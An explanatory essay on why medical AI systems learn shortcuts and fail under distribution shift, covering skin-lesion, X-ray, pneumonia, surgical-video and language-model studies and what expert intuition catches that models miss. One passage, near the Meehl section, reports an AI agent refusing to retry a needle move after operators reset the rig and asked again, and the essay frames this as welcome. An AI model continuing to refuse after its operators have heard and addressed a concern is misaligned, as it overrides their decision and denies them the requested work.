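Suppose a clinic buys this model, and its nurses ink every mole before photographing it. The ink no longer carries any information, and the true risk is still 20%, but the model returns 67% for every patient, which causes false alarms. Its average error rises to 0.96, nearly twice that of the model that gave everyone 20%. In a clinic that never uses ink, the same model misses cancers because it returns 5% for every patient, although 20% of them have cancer.

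A real network would combine the ink with the mole's appearance. In the invented data, ink is eight times as common on cancers as on benign moles, so it multiplies the odds of cancer by eight, provided that ink and appearance are unrelated among moles with the same diagnosis. If a mole looks 10% likely to be cancer, its odds are 1 to 9, and ink raises them to 8 to 9, a probability of 47%. If a mole looks 95% likely to be cancer, ink raises the probability only to 99%. The shortcut therefore distorts the network's estimates most for ordinary and doubtful moles, where a doctor has the most use for a second opinion.

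### Ink on real moles, and drains in collapsed lungs

Winkler and colleagues, in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), tested a network that regulators had approved as a medical device for the European market. Its training set had more than 120,000 images. The researchers photographed the same 130 moles before and after inking the skin, then cropped the ink out of the pictures. The results, converted from percentages to counts, were as follows.

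| Version of the image | Melanomas flagged, out of 23 | Harmless moles wrongly flagged, out of 107 |
|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 17 |
| With ink | 23 | 58 |
| Ink cropped out | 23 | 3 |

The moles were the same each time, so it is hard to explain the 41 extra false alarms by anything but the ink. Winkler and colleagues suspect, but did not show, that ink was more common on melanomas in the training images. If it was, this is a real case of the invented example. Cropping also gave better results than the original unmarked photographs, perhaps because it removed something else around the moles that had misled the network, or because the closer view helped. The gain of one melanoma means little in a group of 23.

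False alarms about moles lead to unnecessary biopsies. A shortcut in chest X-rays was more dangerous, because it led a network to miss the patients who most needed help. A pneumothorax is a lung collapsed by air that has leaked into the chest, and doctors treat it by inserting a tube, called a chest drain, to let the air out. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. The labels recorded whether a patient had a pneumothorax, but not whether a doctor had already treated it.

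The network's AUC for pneumothorax (collapsed lung) was 0.87. The AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen case with the disease higher than a randomly chosen case without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. He then labelled each collapsed lung in the test set by whether it had a drain, and 80 per cent did. The AUC was 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

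The network did best on patients whose collapsed lung had already been diagnosed and treated, which usually makes it harmless. Because these patients were the majority, the overall figure of 0.87 hid the network's worse performance on untreated patients, who can die from the condition.

The evidence that drains affected the X-ray model's results is weaker than the evidence that ink affected the mole classifier's. Winkler and colleagues compared the same moles with and without ink, whereas the X-ray comparison was between different patients. Collapsed lungs with drains may also have been easier to see or more accurately labelled, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues expected better labels to explain part of the gap. Whatever the cause, a hospital that wanted to find untreated collapsed lungs would have got a much worse detector than the headline figure suggested.

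### Why asthma seemed to protect people from pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large American project in the mid-1990s that trained models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die. The plan was to admit patients at high risk and treat the rest at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression, an older method that adds up a weight for each fact about the patient. The researchers also tried a program that derived if-then rules from the records, and one of its rules was that patients with asthma had a *lower* risk of dying from pneumonia.

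The pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent patients with both asthma and pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died at a lower rate than the general population. A model that used this pattern to decide whom to send home would have denied such patients the treatment that was keeping them alive.

The researchers inferred from the rule learner that the neural networks had made the same mistake about asthma, though nobody demonstrated it. The inference seems sound, since logistic regression had picked up the pattern too. They could have repaired the networks, for example by removing asthma from the inputs, but they decided against using them because of what else the networks might have learned. For instance, pregnant women with pneumonia might also get more intensive care, and a network could have learned that pregnancy was protective.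 The researchers used logistic regression instead, in which anyone could see and change the weight for asthma.

An ordinary accuracy test would not have caught this error, even with data from another hospital, if that hospital also sent its asthma patients to intensive care. Those patients would have survived there too, so the low predicted risk would have counted as correct. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2022) says the original model is correct for an insurer but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide treatment. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the usual care, but a doctor deciding whether to admit a patient needs to know what would happen without that care.

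Twenty years after the original project, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of its datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 facts about each, and fitted a newer kind of readable model. It adds up separate contributions:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = baseline + *f*(age) + *f*(asthma) + … + *f*(age and cancer together) + …

Here *p* is the patient's probability of dying. Each *f* is a curve that the computer fits to the data, and a person can view it as a graph. The model had 56 such terms, one for each of 46 facts and 10 for pairs of facts. The baseline was about −2.2, which corresponds to a risk of 10%, and a contribution of +1 raises that risk to about 23%.

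The asthma graph showed a negative contribution, just as the rules had in the 1990s. A doctor can set the contribution to zero or redraw it as positive without changing the rest of the model. The graphs also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for similar reasons. The original team had not noticed these patterns. Another graph was oddly flat for heart rates between 40 and 120. The data coded every normal rate as zero, so no patient had a recorded heart rate in that range.

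The readable model was at least as accurate as two popular methods that are much harder to read, with an AUC of 0.857 against their 0.846 and 0.849. But its inputs were 46 recorded facts that doctors already had names for, which made its task much easier than analyzing a video of a gallbladder.

### Shortcuts in newer models

These models all date from 2019 or earlier, but research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that the underlying problem persists. *Beyond Metadata* (2026), a paper on finding patient groups that a model handles badly, still attributes such failures to shortcuts, including marks left by a particular site's equipment and traces of the care a patient has received. It bases this on earlier studies, so it is better evidence of what researchers still worry about than of how often current products fail.

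General-purpose AI models that can interpret images provide more direct evidence. *Surg-R1* (2026) compares a model built for surgery with GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, general models from OpenAI and Google that newer versions have since replaced. In naming the phase of a gallbladder operation, Surg-R1 was right 81% of the time and Gemini 3.0 Pro about 52%. The general models often labelled dissection as retraction (pulling tissue aside). An instrument was pulling on the tissue, but the surgeon was doing this to expose the critical view of safety. Surg-R1's developers ran this comparison themselves. On videos of stomach bypass operations, their model scored only 50% and GPT-5.1 scored 29%.

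Shortcuts can also arise in models that generate a patient's possible future. These models learn from millions of health records and produce, say, 100 imaginary continuations of one patient's record. If 60 include a return to hospital, the predicted risk is 60%. *Why 'Zero-Shot' Clinical Predictions Are Risky* (2026), a commentary from Stanford's AI institute (HAI), recommends checking whether such forecasts depend on administrative entries such as discharge codes instead of the patient's illness.

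None of these three papers repeats the ink or drain experiment on a current product, so a hospital can't assume that a new skin or X-ray model has the old fault, or that training on more images has removed it. The hospital has to ask the manufacturer for that test.

### When the system moves to another hospital

A distribution shift is a difference between the cases in a system's training data and the cases it is used on. The clinic that inked every mole was one example, where the model failed because it relied on a shortcut. But a shift can also cause errors in a model that relies on the right features, if those features look different in the new place. Surgeons hold the gallbladder at different angles, use different instruments and do the steps in a different order, and a camera from another manufacturer may make the tissue look a different colour.

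Renz-Kiefel, Lünse and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-hospital transferability of AI*, measured this in gallbladder removal. Their software recognises which phase of the operation a video shows. One network analyses each frame, and another uses the sequence of frames to correct implausible jumps between phases. A duct alarm might use phase recognition to switch on shortly before clipping begins. The researchers had publicly available videos of 104 operations from three centres, and they tested the software on 21 operations they had recorded themselves.

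A model trained on local recordings alone labelled only about 79.7% of the local video correctly. Models trained only on the public operations did significantly worse on the local videos, even though the public collection was larger. Training on both gave the best result. A product developed entirely elsewhere may therefore need recordings from a hospital before it performs well there, and the developer's own accuracy figure is a poor guide to the accuracy that hospital will get.

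Members of the same group had earlier reported a more reassuring result, up to 82% accuracy on six operations from another hospital (Wisotzky, Renz-Kiefel and colleagues, 2023). Six operations are too few to represent a hospital's range of surgeons and patients, so a buyer shouldn't rely much on a test that small.

One reason for the difference between hospitals is that people tidy up public datasets. Kirtac, Aydin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Surgical Phase Recognition* that Cholec80, the best-known public collection of gallbladder videos, leaves out irregular phases. The training data for a model built on it therefore has no examples of some of what happens when an operation goes badly, which is when a surgeon would most want help.

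Some learned systems do transfer well to a new centre. *Development of an AI-driven digital assistance system for real-time safety evaluation*, an October 2025 study of keyhole liver surgery, tested a phase recogniser on 122 videos from a centre that had contributed no training data. Without retraining, the model was 89.5% accurate, close to the 91% its developers had measured before. The operation had only five phases, which may have made the task easier.

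Performance can also collapse completely on images from a new source. *A quantum-inspired cross-attention fusion network for multi-class eye disease classification*, from October 2026, describes a model that correctly identified every image of diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes, in its developers' own test data. It identified none of the 457 images of the disease from an outside collection, and the highest probability of retinopathy it gave any of them was 0.17. The training images mostly showed advanced disease, while the outside ones had a different mix of severity and a different colour tint. Correcting the colours restored part of the performance.

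The developers attribute this to the shift "rather than a simple model failure". That explanation is useful to an engineer, but a patient with undetected retinopathy would be no better off. The failure was also silent, because a low probability of retinopathy looks the same on the screen whether the eye is healthy or the camera is unfamiliar.

Developers are working on easier ways to adapt a model to a new site. *Recognizing Surgical Phases Anywhere* (2025) presents a method that needs only a few labelled local examples and adjustments during use. An adapted model behaves differently from the one the developer tested, so the hospital needs to test it again.

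### An exam with the right answer removed

Large language models score close to 100% on some medical exams. They may work out the answers, or pick the option that usually goes with the words in the question. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test to separate these possibilities. The researchers took 100 multiple-choice questions from a standard collection and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". In one question, this replaced "Reassurance", which had been the right response to the patient. A clinician checked that the new option was correct, which left 68 usable questions.

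The medical facts in each question stayed the same. Someone who works out that the patient needs reassurance will see that this option is missing and choose "None of the other answers". But a model that matches words in the question to a familiar option no longer has that option to choose.

All six models did worse. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 63 correct answers to 57, and o3-mini from 65 to 54. Llama-3.3-70B lost almost half, falling from 55 to 29. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each lost between 18 and 25.

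This is good evidence that the original scores depended partly on the familiar answer being there, but weaker evidence that the models were only matching patterns. "None of the other answers" is rarely the right choice in ordinary exams, so a model could have learned to avoid it, which would also be a shortcut. The changed questions may also be harder for anyone, because they require ruling out every other option instead of recognising the best one. Bedi and colleagues did not give the test to doctors, so we don't know how far human scores would fall. The estimates are also rough because there were only 68 questions, and the true drop in DeepSeek-R1's score could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 19 percentage points.

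DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which lost the least, were the only two reasoning models in the test, meaning models trained to work through intermediate steps before answering. Their results suggest that newer reasoning models would also lose less, but don't prove it. By now, a high score on this test might partly reflect exposure to it during training.

More realistic tests also show progress with remaining gaps. *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026) summarises a Stanford and Harvard network's review of 2025 research. Researchers had begun to test models on simulated health records and conversations with patients. Reasoning models did better than others on these tests, but they still lost track of context, overlooked critical information and confidently pursued wrong lines of thought. Many of the models in the review were already out of date when it appeared. Handler also reports that of more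 than 500 studies of medical AI, nearly half used exam-style questions and only 5% used real patient data, so many published accuracy figures come from the kind of test that Bedi and colleagues showed to be fragile.

### What the available checks find, and what they miss

The duct alarm from the beginning could easily learn a shortcut. Surgeons who clear the hepatocystic triangle properly usually bring in the clip applier only afterwards. If the training videos come mostly from such surgeons, a visible clip applier predicts the label "cleared". A network that learned this would raise its scores whenever the clip applier appeared, and the alarm would stop just as a surgeon was about to clip too early.

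The most convincing way to find such a fault is to change only one feature of the input, as Winkler and colleagues did with ink. The alarm's makers could film an uncleared triangle in a pig specimen with and without a clip applier in view. The scores should barely differ. If they are higher with the applier in view, the makers have found the shortcut and know how strong it is. Editing the instrument into existing video would be cheaper, but the network might react to traces of the editing instead.

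This check only finds shortcuts that somebody thought to test for. A heat map marks the parts of an image that most affected the score, so it can suggest candidates, and Winkler and colleagues' heat maps highlighted the ink. But a heat map that highlights the triangle doesn't show whether the network responded to its anatomy or to the way light reflects off it. The makers also need to repeat the check for every new version, because equally accurate models can depend on different features.

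Subgroup results are useful when nobody has a particular shortcut in mind. *Shifted Window Temporal Transformer for YOLO-Guided Phase Recognition in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy Surgery* (2026) reports 92% accuracy for a model that recognises phases in Cholec80. Two long dissection phases supply 77% of the test images, and the model recognised 97% and 90% of the images in them. It recognised only 71% of the images from the phase in which the surgeon takes the gallbladder out. It recognised 93% of the images from clipping and cutting, so an alarm that relied on this model to detect that phase would have been off for about 7% of the images in which it was needed.

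Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the groups. In the first, specialists list and label the important groups in advance. When a radiologist did this for a hip fracture detector with an AUC of 0.994, the labels showed that the model found 98% of all fractures but only 90% of the subtle ones. This method misses any group that the specialists leave off the list. In the second, a specialist looks for a pattern in the model's errors, which is how the problem with chest drains was discovered. This method can miss a rare but dangerous group that produces too few errors for anyone to notice.

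They also had a computer group the test cases by how similarly the network represented them, and compared the groups' error rates. In the X-rays of collapsed lungs, 84% of the cases in the low-error group had a drain, compared with 17% in the high-error group, so a person comparing the two groups would probably have noticed the difference. The same method failed to separate the relevant groups in a collection of bone and joint X-rays. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) offers a likely reason. Training tends to make a network discard variation that seems irrelevant to the label, so the feature that explains the errors may no longer be visible inside it.

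Hospital records don't solve this, because they rarely contain details such as how a technician processed an image. Automatic alarms for unfamiliar inputs don't solve it either. According to the same paper, they catch images that are very different from the training data but are poor at detecting subtle changes in how a machine took the image, even when these changes make the model perform worse.

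For the duct alarm, a committee could ask for separate results on emergency operations, badly inflamed gallbladders, patients with obesity and robot-assisted operations. It should also ask how many cases each group contains, because small groups give imprecise results. With 23 melanomas, plausible values for the skin model's sensitivity without ink ranged from 79% to 99%, and many important surgical groups will have fewer than 23 cases.

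Data from other sites can reveal unsuspected problems, as the eye model showed. *Hepatocellular Carcinoma Segmentation on MRI*, published in September 2026, found that an unchanged model for outlining liver tumours often missed tumours completely in outside scans, and that its performance depended on how long after the injection of contrast dye the scan was taken. Readers of such studies should look for the results at the threshold the product uses. *A Resource-Efficient Hybrid Deep Learning Framework with External Validation*, from August 2026, reports an AUC of 0.960 for detecting brain bleeds in scans from an emergency centre in Iraq, but at the default threshold the model's sensitivity was 77%, so it missed nearly a quarter of the positive cases.

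Testing on outside data won't expose a shortcut that holds everywhere. Hospitals everywhere treat collapsed lungs with drains, so a detector that relies on drains can do well on X-rays from many hospitals. A system that relies on the clip applier can also do well if careful surgeons everywhere bring it in at the same point in the operation. To catch these faults, the outside data must include enough labeled exceptions, such as collapsed lungs without drains and premature clipping.

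A readable model allows a doctor to find a fault without knowing in advance what to test, which is how the asthma error was found. The doctor still has to recognise that a pattern is wrong, which is harder with a slightly excessive weight for a blood test than with "asthma lowers risk". Removing the asthma term may also leave part of the error if the model can recover the same information from wheezing or chronic lung disease. Larger models are also harder to read. Caruana and colleagues built a second model with nearly 4,000 facts about each patient, and they showed the six most important terms for each of three patients instead of examining the whole model.

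To work on video, a readable model first needs the pixels turned into facts. The duct alarm could have one network measure the remaining fat and count the structures that enter the gallbladder, then combine these measurements in a formula that a surgeon can inspect. The surgeon would see at once if the formula gave credit for a clip applier. But the network might still have used the clip applier to decide how much fat was left, so the makers would have to test it like any other network, with altered inputs, subgroups and outside videos. Even then, they would not discover that the alarm overlooks the low-joining duct in last week's scan report, because that information never reaches the model.

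## Which signals experts notice that machines miss

More training video would not help the duct alarm account for the low-joining duct, because that duct appears only in the scan report. Machines miss other signals for other reasons, and a committee needs to know which reason applies to choose a remedy.

### Four reasons for missing a signal

Some signals never enter the system. A surgeon may smell that the bowel has a hole in it, or feel through an instrument that the gallbladder wall is hard, which can mean cancer. A scrub nurse may remark that the duct looks wide, or go quiet. None of this appears in the video. Makers can sometimes add the missing input, for example with a force sensor on the instrument or a link to the scan report. A colleague's unease is much harder to capture, and some facts aren't in any record until the operation begins. Hemanga Bhattacharjee, a surgeon in Delhi,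 says in Rediff's *Robot-Assisted Surgery Revolutionises Gallbladder Operations At AIIMS* (2026) that the extent of inflammation and changes in the anatomy are not always apparent before gallbladder surgery.

Other signals are visible, but the training videos contained too few examples for the network to learn them. About one person in 4,000 has two gallbladders, so a collection of 500 operations will probably include none. Most surgeons have never seen a double gallbladder either, but a surgeon who finds an extra tube can trace it to see what it drains. The network can only apply parameters fitted to patients with one gallbladder.

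The same sight can also mean different things at different moments. Greenish bile around the gallbladder is usually harmless if the surgeon has just nicked the gallbladder wall, which happens often. If the wall is intact, the bile must be coming from somewhere else, possibly a cut duct. The two pictures may be identical, so a network that scores one frame at a time can't tell them apart. A system has to keep track of what happened earlier in the operation to do so.

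Finally, a system may have the relevant facts but continue when it should stop and ask. Suppose a surgeon puts a clip on what looks like the cystic duct, and the clip is too short to close it. Cystic ducts are usually narrow, so a careful surgeon takes this as a sign that the tube may be the common bile duct. She might call a colleague or inject dye and take an X-ray of the ducts. An automatic clip applier might select a longer clip.

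In *How Does AI Augment Surgeon Judgment and Creative Thinking Skills?*, the American surgeons Weiman and Behrman (2026) ask whether a computer could learn to recognise a situation it can't handle and abandon the operation. Their examples are unusual anatomy, arterial bleeding and a punctured bowel, where a surgeon at a robot's console can still open the patient and finish by hand.

NDTV's *An AI Agent Just Performed A Brain Operation* describes a recent experiment on a mouse in which an AI agent (a language model that can operate equipment) controlled an injection needle. The agent calculated a target 34 mm along one axis, but the rig's range was only 30 mm, so a fixed software limit blocked the move and the agent declined to retry. The team reset the reference point and asked it to try again, but it refused to make a third attempt. The controller no longer had the rig's correct position,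 and people had to correct the code.

So a learned system can stop when something is wrong, and even stay stopped under pressure to continue. But a hand-written check detected this problem, and it would have passed a wrong target of 25 mm. The account also comes from the head of the company that ran the experiment.

### Meehl's broken leg

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl gave the best-known example of a fact that a good forecast leaves out. Suppose an equation predicts from a professor's age, subject and personality that he has a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight. Then his doctor mentions that the professor has just broken his leg. Broken legs are so rare that the equation has no term for them, so anyone sensible would now ignore it, even if it works well for professors in general.

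Most of Meehl's evidence favoured the equations, though people often use this example to defend expert judgment. He reviewed about 20 studies in which clinicians and statistical methods had predicted the same outcomes, and the clinicians almost never did better. Grove and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, found much the same in 136 studies from medicine and psychology. The statistical method was clearly better in almost half of them, clinicians were clearly better in only eight, and the two did about equally well in the rest. Grove and Meehl had earlier attributed such exceptions to chance and to clinicians having more information than the formula.

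A clinician who knows a decisive fact that the equation leaves out, such as a broken leg, should still predict better than the equation. But clinicians see such exceptions too often. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989) concluded in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* that clinicians who are free to overrule a formula make more wrong changes than right ones.

An invented example shows how much accuracy an expert can lose by overruling a formula too often. Suppose a formula makes 1,000 yes-or-no forecasts and gets 900 right, and that ten of its 100 errors involve a real broken leg. An expert who overrules it only in those ten cases raises the number of correct forecasts to 910. If she also overrules it in 90 other cases that only feel unusual, the number falls to about 836, because the formula was probably right in about 82 of those 90.

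Doctors don't always make good use of a language model's advice either. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a comment in *Nature Medicine*, lists a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 doctors worked through six written cases. The doctors averaged 74% on their own and 76% with GPT-4, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. They may have overruled good answers or failed to ask for them, and the scores don't show which.

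Meehl's doctor is right to overrule the equation because it is almost certain that the leg is broken and that a man with a freshly broken leg stays at home. The evidence about the low-joining duct is nearly as strong, because a radiologist has described the duct and we know from anatomy what would happen if the surgeon cut it. A surgeon's feeling that something looks odd is much weaker evidence.

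A surgeon's unease can still justify a pause when the duct alarm is silent, since she loses only a few minutes on a second look if her unease was unfounded. But if she goes ahead despite an alarm because she thinks this patient is an exception, she may cut the common bile duct.

### When is a hunch worth trusting?

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career studying the errors of intuitive judgment, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and other experts whose intuitions were often very good. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they tried to work out why their views differed so much. They agreed on two conditions for reliable intuition. The situation must contain cues that reliably predict what happens next, and the expert must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues. An expert's confidence is poor evidence that either condition holds.

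Experienced nurses in intensive care for newborns could tell that a baby was developing a serious infection before blood tests showed it, but at first they couldn't say how. Researchers went through individual cases with them and drew up a list of the cues they used, some of which were missing from the medical literature.

Gallbladder surgery meets the two conditions for some judgments but not for others. A surgeon who tears an artery sees blood at once, so she can learn which tissue is likely to bleed. Feedback about mistaking one duct for another is rare and slow. At two to eight injuries per 1,000 operations, a surgeon who does 100 operations a year will injure a duct about once every 15 months to five years, and she may not find out until the patient falls ill. She can therefore have excellent instincts about bleeding but still be poor at judging whether she has found the right duct.

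Sensing danger also does no good unless the surgeon changes what she is doing. The Toronto surgeon Carol-anne Moulton and her colleagues described the ability to make that change in *Slowing Down When You Should* (2007). Much of an experienced surgeon's work is automatic, which leaves some attention free for talking or teaching, but at certain moments she has to switch to deliberate, effortful thought.

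Moulton and colleagues studied the switch by interviewing 28 surgeons and watching operations on the liver, pancreas and bile ducts. Surgeons planned some of the slowing because they knew a step was dangerous or a patient's anatomy was unusual. At other times they were reacting to a surprise. Some stopped the operation, some got rid of distractions such as music or conversation, and some just took slightly more care, which an observer could easily miss. Interviews and observation can show how surgeons slow down, but not how often they fail to or how many injuries slowing down prevents.

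Way and colleagues (2003), in *Causes and Prevention of Laparoscopic Bile Duct Injuries*, found that surgeons who injured a duct had usually noticed nothing wrong. The researchers analysed 252 injuries using clinical records, X-rays and 22 videotapes of the original operations. They attributed 97% of the injuries mainly to a visual illusion and only 3% to poor technique. In the most common type, the surgeon deliberately cut the common bile duct, firmly believing it was the cystic duct. Surgeons recognised the injury during the operation in only 64 cases, and early enough to limit the damage in only 15. Many surgeons described the operation as routine in their notes.

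The study included only operations that had gone wrong, so it can't measure how often surgeons notice a danger and avoid it. Way and colleagues also had to use written records to reconstruct what most of the surgeons had seen. Even so, their findings are strong evidence against using a surgeon's perception as the standard for judging a machine. A second reading of the anatomy would be most valuable when the surgeon has no doubts.

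Whether a learned system can provide that reading depends partly on who labelled its training data. According to SAGES's *Critical View of Safety (CVS) Challenge Summary Report* (2025), research groups had been using inconsistent labels for the critical view, often made by only a few annotators or by non-experts. The challenge set out to replace these with expert labels. But experts can fall for the illusion too, and a network trained on their mistakes will make the same error as a surgeon who is about to cut the wrong duct. Builders could reduce this risk by including videos of operations that ended in an injury, because the later repair usually shows which duct the surgeon had cut.

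### Nurses' worry, and a model that detects it

Ward nurses can learn from experience more easily than surgeons trying to identify a duct, because nurses watch many patients for hours at a time and often see within a day or two who gets worse.

Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2015), in *Nurses’ worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, reviewed 18 studies of what makes nurses worry. They sorted the signs into ten groups, including changes in breathing, agitation, patients saying they feel unwell, and nurses' conviction that something is wrong when they can't say why. Nurses sometimes worried about patients whose vital signs, such as pulse and blood pressure, had not changed.

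A 2016 study by the same group followed 3,522 patients on surgical wards, 102 of whom later needed unplanned intensive care or died unexpectedly. A score based on vital signs had an AUC of 0.86 for predicting these outcomes, and adding the nurses' signs of worry raised it to 0.91. This suggests that worry carries information that vital signs lack. Part of the gain may be circular, though, because a worried nurse calls for help, which can lead to the transfer that her worry appears to have predicted.

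Sarah Rossetti at Columbia University and her colleagues found a way to use this worry without asking nurses to report it. University of Colorado Anschutz's *Nurses Power AI Model to Improve Care of Hospitalized Patients* explains that the method relies on nurses changing how they measure a patient when they are concerned. A nurse might take someone's blood pressure more often than the hospital requires, or add a comment to the chart. Other staff rarely see these comments, according to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*.

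Rossetti's team trained a model called CONCERN on records from 217,166 hospital stays. It uses how nurses have charted a patient over the past 24 hours to estimate the risk that the patient will deteriorate in the next 24. Every hour it updates a green, yellow or red mark beside the patient's name, which the whole care team can see.

Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, tested the model in 74 wards and intensive care units at four American hospitals. They chose half the units at random to see the marks. The trial appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, and the 2024 preprint gives these results:

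| Outcome | Units with CONCERN (33,024 stays) | Other units (27,869 stays) | Difference in risk after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 181 | 265 | 36% lower |
| Sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection | 1,461 | 1,578 | 7.5% lower |
| Unplanned transfers to intensive care | 505 | 377 | 25% higher |
| Average stay | 157.9 hours | 172.7 hours | Not a risk |

The rise in transfers could be a good sign, if doctors were moving patients early enough to help them. But it also made CONCERN's death rate look better, because the analysis counted a death only if it was the patient's first serious event. It therefore left out patients who went to intensive care and died there.

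The raw counts suggest that this can't explain the whole difference. About 314 patients in the CONCERN group would have died at the other units' death rate, 133 more than the 181 recorded. The group would have had about 58 fewer transfers at the other units' transfer rate. Even if all 58 additional transferred patients had died, their deaths would account for less than half of the difference.

The trial took place during the Covid pandemic and covered only two health systems, both in the north-eastern United States. It compared CONCERN with usual care, so it can't show whether a warning based on nurses' charting works better than a similar one based on vital signs.

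A nurse who notices that a patient looks grey will check him more often, and CONCERN detects the extra checks. The model can use this signal without detecting the patient's color or understanding why it worried the nurse. Rossetti says in Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* that the system would not work without nurses' decisions and opinions.

The X-ray network that relied on chest drains also detected signs of care, but those signs appeared too late to be useful. A nurse's extra checks can come before the rest of the team has recognised the danger, so they are worth pointing out.

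Nurses' checks can stop being a reliable sign of danger even if the patients don't change. If a hospital orders hourly checks for everyone, a worried nurse's extra checks will be harder to pick out. If nurses come to trust the green mark and check patients who have it less often, the model will lose the information it depends on. Short staffing might have the same effect, but the trial is somewhat reassuring because its results were good even though hospitals were badly understaffed at the time.

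The makers of the duct alarm could borrow the idea and treat a pause or a change of pace as a sign that the surgeon has doubts. That might help alert a senior colleague elsewhere in the hospital. But most of the surgeons Way and colleagues studied had no doubts, so an alarm based on hesitation would not sound when a confident surgeon cut the wrong duct.

### Contextual errors and an emergency test

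Language models can take in far more of a patient's situation than a video network can, because anyone can describe it to them in words, but they can still miss what matters. *Scaling medical AI across clinical contexts* (2026), by Li, Zitnik and colleagues, uses the term "contextual errors" for outputs that look plausible but leave out critical information about the patient or the situation. For instance, a model might conclude that a patient doesn't need an urgent operation because his abdomen is soft and painless. That finding is much less reassuring if he takes high doses of steroids, which can hide the signs of an infected abdomen.

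Li and colleagues argue that the usual ways of adapting a model to a new setting, such as further training or better prompts, don't scale well. They propose "context switching", in which a model adjusts its reasoning to the patient, specialty and hospital while in use, without retraining. This is a plan for future systems. It could help a model account for the steroids, but only if someone has entered them in the record.

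In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 short cases to test ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched for the public in January 2026. They varied details such as the patient's race and whether relatives played down the symptoms. The model had to choose one of four answers, from staying at home to going to the emergency department now. In the cases that three doctors had classed as clear emergencies, 33 of 64 responses told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The model made no such mistake in 128 responses about textbook emergencies such as stroke.

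Most of the errors concerned a man with asthma who was still wheezing after four doses from his inhaler. In one version of the case, his blood carbon dioxide was just above normal, which would mean little in many patients. But someone having an asthma attack usually breathes fast, which lowers carbon dioxide, so a raised level can mean that he is tiring and may soon stop breathing adequately. The model identified the raised level as an early sign of poor ventilation but gave it too little weight, partly because the man could still speak in full sentences.

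An irrelevant fact could also change the response. When a 27-year-old man wrote that he had thought about taking a lot of pills, ChatGPT Health displayed a crisis helpline in all 16 versions of the case. When the researchers added normal blood test results, which don't make a suicidal patient safer, the helpline disappeared from all 16.

The figure of 33 in 64 is much less informative than it looks. All 64 responses came from four cases covering only two illnesses, and the asthma patient accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the original cases to six other models in several formats. On the same four emergencies, the models underestimated the urgency in 17% of responses to the original prompt. The rate was 50% when the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's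 words and let the models answer freely, and 21% when the models had to answer the rewritten cases with a single letter.

In every free-text answer counted as an error, the main advice was to see a doctor the same day, which the scoring treated as "within 24 to 48 hours". Doctors also disagreed about the right answer. Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote that no experienced clinician would delay in such cases, but the doctor who reviewed answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not think the asthma patient needed to go straight to the emergency department.

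The original prompt also told the model to choose an answer even if it would normally ask questions first. When the six models could answer freely, 37% of their responses included a direct question and 60% made the advice depend on something the patient could check or watch for, such as a blood sugar reading. So the original test had ruled out the behaviour that matters most when information is missing. Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't give the models the patient's reply, so their study can't show whether asking leads to better advice. They also had no access to ChatGPT Health, so their study doesn't challenge the helpline result.

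Newer models still sometimes underestimated urgency in a separate test on breathing problems. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in 4 of 50 responses to high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. The two tests used different cases, so these rates don't show whether models have improved.

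### What a text consultation leaves out

Language models have outscored doctors in most recent comparisons. The *Nature Medicine* comment lists eight studies published between 2024 and 2026, and in every one the model alone scored higher than the doctors. In three of them, primary care doctors and a model held text conversations with actors playing patients. Tu and colleagues found that the model's first-choice diagnosis was right in 78% of cases, compared with 66% for the doctors. Liévin and colleagues judged 95% of the model's treatment plans appropriate after the first visit, compared with 72% of the doctors'.

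The doctors in these comparisons were not used to typing to patients, which probably lowered their scores. They also could not see patients' expressions and movements, hear their tone of voice or physically examine them, so they lacked many of the signals that a doctor in the room would have had and a model would not.

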